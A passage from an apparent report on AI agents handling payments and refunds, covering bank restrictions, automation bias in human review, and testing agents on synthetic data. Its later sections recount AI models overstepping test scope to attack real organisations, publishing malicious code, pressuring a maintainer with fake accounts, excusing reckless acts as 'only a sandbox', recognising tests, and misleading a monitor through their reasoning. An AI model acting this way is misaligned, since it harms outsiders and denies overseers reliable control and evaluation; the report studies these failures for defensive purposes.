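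The banks can enforce the limit on these connections because they control what each one can do. The ban on logging in is harder to enforce when an agent uses a customer's own password. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity follows the user's instructions. Detection works at least sometimes. PYMNTS reports that Charles Schwab, a broker with a similar ban, blocks Muse dozens of times a week. Mills's sources also described agents contacting banks' call centres. Even if a bank blocks an agent from its website, the agent may still persuade an employee to move money.

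#### Security, liability and deposits

Dimon cited security, arguing that outside agents were too risky for customers and the bank. He said JPMorgan would keep them out until it had built tools to protect customers. Mills's sources said some agents had appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, but a Morgan Stanley spokesperson denied that the bank had seen any "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

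Bank of America's main concern was who is ultimately liable for a payment that an AI agent authorises, and it is keeping its restriction while it works this out. It is also talking to agent providers about customers who might be unable to trace money an agent has moved. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and that officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises an agent and who pays when something goes wrong.

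The banks also have money at stake. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, and a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could automatically move households' spare cash to accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half the three banks' combined annual earnings. The likely loss is smaller, because the banks would probably not have to pay interest on the entire balance, but even a fraction of that sum would be a strong motive. According to Albu, lenders themselves had told regulators about the risk to deposits.

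The security concern is real because agents have been using customers' passwords and banks struggle to identify them. But a ban on moving money protects banks' low-interest deposits just as well as it protects customers, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive counts. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own service, Smart Cash, to move customers' idle money. One way to judge the motives is to see whether banks admit outside agents once those agents can identify themselves and prove a customer's permission. Hong reports that Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing Poppy, a standard for this.

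#### Changes since October

송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citigroup changed its online terms in November to treat anything an outside agent does with a customer's access as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, make customers responsible for their agents' mistakes, according to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*.

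As in *Moffatt*, the loss falls on whoever put the AI system to work. Air Canada chose the chatbot, so it had to pay its customer. Here the bank's customer chooses the agent and bears the loss. The comparison is weaker for hacking, because a customer is poorly placed to judge how well Meta or another supplier protects an agent. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are shifting these losses to customers unfairly.

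The ban on acting was never universal, and it may be starting to loosen. Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* reports that some smaller American banks already give agents access to accounts. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December JPMorgan was discussing with technology companies how agents could make purchases with its customers' Chase cards. If those talks succeed, JPMorgan will let outside agents spend its customers' money through a channel it helped design. Card purchases also threaten the bank's deposits less than agents moving customers' savings to a competitor would.

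## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's errors

When clerks review every refund, they reduce the harm from the agent's mistakes only by rejecting its bad proposals. This is true whether a clerk makes the payment or the agent makes it after a clerk approves. The arithmetic is simple:

*Errors that get through = the agent's errors × the share of them that reviewers miss*

The refund agent makes ten wrong proposals a day, and the retailer pays the same seven clerks however many of these they catch. If they catch 80%, two wrong refunds go out and cost the retailer $80. If they catch 30%, seven go out and cost $280.

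A more accurate agent doesn't necessarily reduce the losses. Suppose a new model cuts the errors from ten a day to five, and the clerks see so few mistakes that they start to skim and catch only 30% of them instead of 80%. An average of 3.5 wrong refunds would then get through each day, up from two.

The retailer can't tell from its payment records what share of the agent's wrong refunds its clerks miss, because an approved wrong refund looks the same as a correct one. Experiments in which researchers know which advice is wrong give a better estimate, though the results vary widely.

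### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it in older automated systems: users overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. A clerk reviewing an agent's refund recommendations could make either mistake.

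Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can score a decision against a known diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9% on average. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

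Training evidently didn't fully protect the physicians from the AI's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than the average. However, the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second.

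Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) measured unaided performance in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants, 38% of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0% in the next three.

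Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants accepted about 42% of them. Each block used the same ten recordings, and the participants who gave an answer before seeing the advice did about equally well on those first answers throughout, so the recordings hadn't become harder. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed. A retailer that relies on its clerks to report a broken agent might therefore not learn of the failure for a long time.

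### Volume and long runs of correct proposals

The refund agent is right far more often than the failing heart-sound system, so its errors do less damage in total but are probably harder to spot. With 1,000 requests and seven clerks, each clerk reads about 143 proposals a day, of which one or two are wrong. A clerk may approve a hundred correct proposals in a row before seeing a wrong one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of whether users reject dangerous commands. Claude Code, a coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. The study had 1,053 paid professional testers, and one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, although nothing dangerous would have run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in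 a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing the requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in human review doing badly. The testers also weren't risking their own code, which may have made them careless. Low stakes explain the decline over a session less well, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster than the others from the start.

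Reviewers also do poorly when they have more time and fewer cases. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people were each given six programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the faulty code at four or five out of five. A retailer therefore can't rely on how sure its clerks are that an agent's work is correct.

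Two further tasks contained a defect that made the checks fail visibly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after one of these tasks, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for differences in task difficulty. A visible failure may briefly make people more careful.

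Expertise helps reviewers catch errors somewhat more often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the errors.

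### What the agent shows the reviewer

The agent's note can mislead a clerk by what it includes as well as what it leaves out. A note that quotes a clause from the returns policy and attaches a photograph looks well founded even when the clause applies to a different product.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, recorded their answers, then showed them the answer of an AI assistant called CORA with the sources it cited. In 48 cases, the physician was right and CORA was wrong. When the physicians judged that none of the sources supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only eight of 23 (35%). The researchers didn't assign the sources at random, and harder questions may have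 produced both convincing sources and less certain physicians. Still, the rates differed so much within the same group of reviewers that a single catch rate for human review means little.

A detailed account of the agent's steps can also mislead reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, on an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Only half of the affected participants noticed the estimate. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

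The researchers then tried better displays. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between displays. In the third study, a new interface based on the checklist helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and left them more confident when they missed one. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found no benefit from showing people an automated adviser's reasoning. Participants who could see the reasoning followed 61% of the adviser's wrong recommendations, compared with 51% for those who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

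Some approval requests give the reviewer almost no information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the request displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a user might approve a routine-looking setup script without knowing what code it contained. For the same reason, a request to approve a refund should state the amount, the recipient and what that customer has already received.

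### How often users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide the most data on approval before action in everyday use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests according to an earlier Anthropic figure quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, and 97% according to Anthropic's August 2026 article.

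Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Plans are easier to understand than single commands, and users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. Even so, the contrast suggests that users pay attention when they have something substantial to consider.

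Many users let agents act without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed all permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. In the study of damaged files, 80 of the 290 reports involved actions that the user had allowed the agent to take without asking.

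People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. An Anthropic study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks unusual. That may be a sensible use of attention for code that a programmer can restore, but it works badly for payments because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

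### Where review has worked

Reviewers adopt few of an AI's errors in some settings. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 observations with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its error in only 12. They didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because the 12 exclude cases where the pathologist would have been wrong anyway, but they deferred to the AI far less than the inexperienced radiologists did.

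In another randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of the AI's responses. Cardiologists working with the AI usually identified these and made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% figure includes only hallucinations that the cardiologists reported, so it may omit some that nobody noticed.

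A person and an AI system can also do better together than either does alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which students using a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than both unassisted students and the model alone. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

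Results like these support giving doctors an AI assistant, but they mostly measure how well the AI corrects people, while a retailer that uses clerks as a safeguard needs to know how well people correct the AI. The pathology and cardiology results are more relevant, though both involved specialists with the skill to judge a case for themselves. Clerks come closest to that position when the retailer trains them on the returns policy and lets them open the order history and the customer's photographs instead of relying on the agent's note.

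### Making review stronger

One remedy is to send reviewers fewer, riskier cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited supply that each request depletes. In its example, a reviewer who gets five requests reads each one carefully, while a reviewer on the three-hundredth routine approval approves a malicious action without reading it carefully. The Financial Stability Board similarly suggests that humans approve agents' transactions above a certain value.

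Suppose that nine of the day's ten wrong refunds are for $40 and one is for $2,000, a total of $2,360. If clerks check every refund and catch 30% of errors of every size, the retailer loses an average of $1,652 a day. If they check only refunds above $100 and, with more time for each, catch 80% of the errors there, it loses an average of $760, with $360 from the small refunds and $400 from the large one. About nine wrong refunds go out each day instead of seven, but together they cost less than half as much. The 80% is an assumption, and the rule that selects refunds for checking can miss wrong ones. For example, a fraudster could avoid review by keeping every claim below $100.

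Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites earlier studies in which deciding first reduced reliance on wrong advice, but describes that evidence as preliminary.

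Newer trials are less encouraging about having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice. In the heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to decide first. In the final block, these participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians scored 82% when they decided first and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, but the difference was not significant. The AI scored 87% alone and unaided clinicians 75%, so deferring to it usually helped, and the trial is weak evidence of what happens when the advice is wrong.

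A clerk who decides before seeing the agent's recommendation would still need the six minutes that a request takes unaided, so the agent would save no work. Recording that first decision may be more useful than making the clerk think first, since the participants' first answers to the heart sounds stayed accurate while their final answers got worse. The retailer could send any disagreement between clerk and agent to a second clerk, instead of letting the first one reconsider alone. None of these trials tested that arrangement.

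A retailer can measure the share of errors its clerks miss by planting some. It inserts recommendations it knows are wrong, sets the payment service to block them, and counts how many the clerks reject. If they reject 30 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, and the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. The estimate is only useful if the planted errors resemble real ones, because obvious errors, such as $4,000 for a kettle, are easier to catch.

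Planted errors might also keep clerks alert, but the evidence for this is indirect. In the programming experiment, after Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. There was no comparison group, so the extra practice participants had had by then may explain some or all of the rise. The rapid drop in detection after a single correct task suggests that reminders would need to be frequent. Twenty planted errors a day would take the retailer's clerks an hour in total and triple the number of wrong proposals they see.

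Tracking approvals and overrides takes less work. The Financial Stability Board advises financial institutions to record when staff override an AI system and to investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, since they may be rubber-stamping. If the agent is fairly accurate, though, careful and careless clerks have similar approval rates. Perfect clerks would approve 99% of the refund agent's proposals, clerks who catch 30% of errors would approve 99.7%, and clerks who read nothing would approve 100%. A clerk who rejects nothing in a day may have seen no errors, but rejecting nothing in a month, when about 30 of some 3,000 proposals are wrong, is much more suspicious.

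More overrides don't necessarily mean better review. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases. If a retailer rewarded clerks for rejecting an agent's proposals, the clerks might just refuse honest customers more often. The Financial Stability Board recommends rewarding the quality of oversight decisions instead. A retailer could judge that quality by having a supervisor recheck a sample of both approvals and rejections.

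Warnings can direct reviewers' attention to the cases most likely to contain errors. A general warning seems to help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received information about possible AI errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 physicians in the trial saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. A randomly assigned group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the trial can't show which of the two additions helped.

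Anthropic let an automated check replace most human approvals. In its study, testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A retailer could use a similar check to flag suspicious refunds for its clerks. It would then have to plant some errors among the unflagged refunds too, because clerks may start to assume that unflagged refunds are correct.

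## Testing on synthetic data

A clerk reviewing a live refund often can't tell when the agent's proposal is wrong. In a synthetic-data test, the retailer invents the cases, so it knows the right answer to each one, and a mistake that nobody catches does no harm.

The retailer's synthetic data, or invented records, might include a customer called Maria Lopez who bought a $40 kettle on 3 March, paid with a card that no bank ever issued, and complains that the kettle arrived broken. A programmer can generate such records from rules, for example by drawing prices from a realistic range. The retailer can also train a model on its real order history and have it produce new records with similar patterns. The model can occasionally reproduce a real customer's record almost exactly, so the retailer should compare the model's output with the real records before treating it as harmless.

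The retailer anonymises data by removing names and addresses from real orders. The misspellings and missing dates remain, which makes a test more realistic, but someone may still identify a customer from an unusual set of purchases.

The retailer can also replay past cases by giving the agent last year's requests and comparing its decisions with the clerks'. Real customers wrote these requests, but they can't answer the agent's questions during a replay. If the agent asks for a photograph that the clerk never requested, there is none on file. The clerk's decision may also have been wrong.

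A simulated customer can respond. It is a program, usually a second AI model, that plays a customer and answers the agent's questions.

An isolated test system is a copy of the software with no connection to anything live. Isolation depends on where the agent runs, regardless of the data it uses. The retailer could load real orders into an isolated system. It could also give an agent invented orders but leave it connected to the internet, a mistake that had serious consequences in 2026.

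### Building a test for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer invents 5,000 accounts with 20,000 orders and writes 400 refund requests based on them. 300 of the requests are ordinary, 60 are awkward and 40 are fraudulent. In one awkward request, a customer wants to return one of three items bought under a "three for two" offer.

Each request comes with a brief for the simulated customer, which the agent can't see. In one brief, the customer has dropped a $450 coffee machine and wants the full price back, so she claims it arrived leaking. If the agent asks for a photograph, she sends one of a different machine. If it refuses the refund, she insists a manager has already agreed to it. The right outcome is a refusal or a referral to staff. Without a goal and instructions for what to try next, the simulated customer might accept the first refusal, and the test would end before she put more pressure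 on the agent.

The mock payment system accepts the same calls as the real one and returns the same confirmations and errors, but it only writes entries in a ledger. It should also fail occasionally. For example, if it records a refund and then returns a timeout error, the retailer can see whether the agent issues the refund again.

The scoring rule compares the ledger with the correct outcome for each request. The agent's messages are poor evidence of what it did, because it can write that a refund is on its way without issuing one. The retailer still has to score the messages separately, since a false promise can cost it money, as Air Canada found. The retailer might also fail the agent for certain errors, such as revealing another customer's address, whatever its average score.

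The agent attempts each request five times, with these invented results:

| Type of request | Attempts | Wrong refunds | Error rate | Assumed share of real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,500 | 6 | 0.4% | 95% |
| Awkward | 300 | 18 | 6% | 3% |
| Fraudulent | 200 | 40 | 20% | 2% |

The agent made 64 errors in 2,000 attempts, or 3.2%, but the test deliberately contains far more hard cases than a normal day does. Weighting each error rate by its share of real requests gives a better estimate:

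*0.95 × 0.4% + 0.03 × 6% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.96%*

That is nearly ten wrong refunds a day. But if 6% of real requests are fraudulent and only 91% are ordinary, the same test results imply about 17 a day. The retailer can't learn the true share of fraud from test cases it invented. The five attempts show how consistent the agent is, but the test still covers only 40 frauds.

Before running the test, the retailer should have two clerks work through the cases independently, because a wrong answer key makes good decisions look like errors.

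### When the test system is not isolated

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests that were meant to keep Claude models away from real systems but didn't. Each model had to find secret information hidden on a fictional network, and was told in its prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. In fact, the models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Neither company knew the access was open.

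The models broke into the systems of three real organisations:

- An invented company shared its name with a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
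- An internal research model broke into another company's application. It later concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Isolation can therefore fail even when nobody has left a connection open. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

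Anthropic said the two companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by testing every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs in real time and reading more of the transcripts. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the secret.

At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had arguably been reasonable in treating everything as simulated. It changed its assessment in September, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had read the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that they had been reckless. It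 also regretted using what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything, but its own simulations give some reason for doubt. When Mythos 5 was given routine software and data tasks that it couldn't complete within the boundaries of its test environment, it tried to cross those boundaries in 59% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 never did, so the problem may be largely limited to particular models, but a retailer may not know whether it has bought one of them.

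The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July, but had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

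A refund agent could cause similar trouble on a smaller scale without attacking anyone. If the retailer invents customers with addresses at a popular email provider, some of those addresses will belong to real people, who may then receive confusing emails about kettles. The retailer can avoid this by using web domains reserved for testing. Before the first run, it should also try to open an outside website, send an email and make a payment from inside the test system, and confirm that all three attempts fail. The retailer should also watch for outgoing connections while the test runs.

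### How closely simulations match reality

Even a perfectly isolated test can mislead the retailer if its simulated customers don't behave like real ones. Wang, Zhao and Ma (2027), in *MAS4BE*, measured this difference on a business platform run by the Chinese company Alibaba. They used the platform's records to simulate about 20,000 merchants and the 30 sales representatives who sell them services such as advertising. After 46 days of development, they froze the design and compared simulated purchases with real ones over the next 28 days.

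Across four services, the simulated and real shares of merchants buying for the first time each day had a correlation of up to 0.89, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion. This is a close match, but correlation does not measure differences in overall level, so a simulation with exactly twice the real share every day would also score 1.

The result also applies to groups of merchants, since the simulation doesn't try to predict what an individual merchant will buy. For one service, the correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.82 as the researchers simulated more merchants, probably because individual errors partly cancel out in a large group. A refund agent makes its mistakes in individual conversations, where they can't cancel out. The researchers also didn't let the language model decide purchases by itself, but used a formula fitted to past sales to turn its responses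 into a probability. A simulated customer that consists only of an AI model and a written brief isn't fitted to real behaviour in this way.

The July incidents led two organisations to build their own simulations of similar events and test some of the same models, which provides another useful comparison. Anthropic ran its simulation 150 times with Mythos 5. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) used 100 varied scenarios in which a model had a security exercise to complete and could attack outsiders unconnected to the exercise.

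| Model | Anthropic: runs with at least one severely harmful action | Järviniemi and colleagues: runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's figures should be higher because it counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity. But the two figures for Mythos 5 are fairly close, while those for Mythos 5.1 differ about a hundredfold. Anthropic warns that its rates depend on details of the automated tester and are probably higher than a fixed test would give, since the tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5's rates in both simulations are well above the 21% of AISI's original runs in which it exceeded its scope, although those runs presented different situations.

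Mythos 5 is the worst of the four by a wide margin in both simulations. A retailer could therefore reasonably use a synthetic test to choose between two refund agents that differ a lot, but it would have much less reason to treat the 0.96% from its own test as a forecast.

### What invented records leave out

Programmers who generate records often draw each detail separately, which can make some combinations rarer than they are in reality. Suppose 1% of the retailer's orders go abroad and 2% of all orders are paid for with a gift card. If the program draws the two independently, one order in 5,000 has both. But people abroad might often spend gift cards from relatives. If a quarter of foreign orders involve a gift card, the true figure is one in 400. A set of 1,000 invented requests would probably contain no such order, but the agent would handle two or three on an average day.

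Invented records are also usually too tidy. A real order database may contain a delivery dated before the purchase, two accounts that were badly merged, or prices that an old system stored in cents. Tests on clean data would never reveal that an agent reads 4,000 cents as $4,000. Customers' messages are just as untidy. A customer may forward a long family email with three order numbers in it, or attach a photograph of a handwritten letter.

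Hostile customers are particularly hard to simulate because they learn. On the earlier assumptions, the retailer receives 20 fraudulent requests a day and the agent pays four of them. If fraudsters find and share a story that works nine times in ten, the agent will pay 18. Its score on the 40 planted frauds would stay the same, because those frauds never change.

The hardest cases to include are those nobody thought of. Anthropic admits that before the incidents it had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Neither condition is unusual, but the designers hadn't combined them. Anthropic has since added such exercises to its pre-release tests.

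The retailer can borrow this idea by including requests that the agent can't properly complete, for instance because the order doesn't exist or the payment system is down. The correct response is to stop and tell a member of staff. The retailer can also ask its clerks for the strangest claims they remember, and pay someone from outside the project to try to cheat the agent. These cases will make the test harder to pass, but they still come from people's memory and imagination, so each unexpected live failure should become a new test case.

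### Agents that recognise a test

Simulated people can also reveal that a test is under way, because an AI model writes their messages and, as Anthropic points out, the messages often read that way. If the model being tested notices this, its behaviour could mislead the testers. It may act more recklessly than it would with real customers because it concludes that nothing around it is real, or it may behave better because it concludes that someone is judging its conduct.

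Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both effects in the written reasoning of the eight models they tested. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other six models in fewer than 10%. Astra also attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, but the rate on the real internet can't be inferred from this test.

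Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from being better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it correctly said 45% of the time that its conduct was being tested. A model that writes nothing about being in a test may still be able to recognise one.

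#### AISI's replay

In work published in October 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident itself. In a long task, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the responses to its actions.

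Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When asked about the attack separately, it needed only about four additions, on average, to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would cause harm. After a section was added that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people, and only Opus 5.5 never attacked.

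The replay is good evidence that a model's answers to moral questions can poorly predict what it will do halfway through a task. A retailer therefore learns very little by asking its agent whether it would ever pay a suspicious claim. The replay is weaker evidence of how often models would attack real people, because everything in it was simulated and the models may have noticed. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra for this reason, but found relatively little sign that Mythos 5 had noticed. All their scenarios were also security exercises, run without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so the rates can't be applied to refunds.

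Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test, even if the model wrote that nothing was real. The July incidents support this advice, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while it was attacking real systems.

Anthropic suggests that when models are unsure whether their surroundings are real, they may lean towards thinking they are simulated because so much of their training takes place in simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by writing that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The model was in a sandbox, but a refund agent that reasoned this way about an odd-looking real order could pay out real money.

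The retailer can make invented orders harder to recognize by giving them the same format as real ones and leaving out giveaways, such as a customer called Test User. It should also count every wrong payment in the mock ledger as an error, whatever reason the agent gives. Anthropic found that an AI monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions flagged only about 1% of the actions in the package incident. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

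### The Financial Conduct Authority's two steps

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator, lets firms test AI products on synthetic data and then with real customers. The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) describes both stages. A firm with an early prototype can use the FCA's sandboxes, which provide datasets and computing power. A firm whose product is ready for customers can apply for live testing if it has already tested the product effectively and has a plan for monitoring it afterwards. During live testing, which lasts about six months, the firm monitors the product closely and shares data with the FCA, which offers technical and regulatory advice.

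The FCA launched its Supercharged Sandbox with the chipmaker Nvidia in June 2025, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulator FCA Launches Supervised AI Trials for Banks*. Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to give the second group of firms access to Claude.

Live testing began in late 2025 with a first group that included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026). A second group started in April 2026, and Retail Banker International (2026) lists Barclays, Lloyds, UBS and the payments company GoCardless among its eight members. The second group is testing uses such as investment guidance, money laundering checks and payments by agents. The trials involve real customers in a controlled setting. Of these uses, payments by agents are the most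 similar to the retailer's refunds.

Aveni, which sells AI to financial firms, used the sandbox to develop a product for checking AI agents and is now applying for live testing. Aveni says the sandbox proved that its approach works, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It describes live testing as the step that matters for real-world use.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice from both schemes and from the regulator's wider supervision. The second group finishes testing at the end of the year, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation would be especially useful if it counted the faults that firms found only once real customers were involved, after their products had passed every earlier test.

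## Reduced transaction limits

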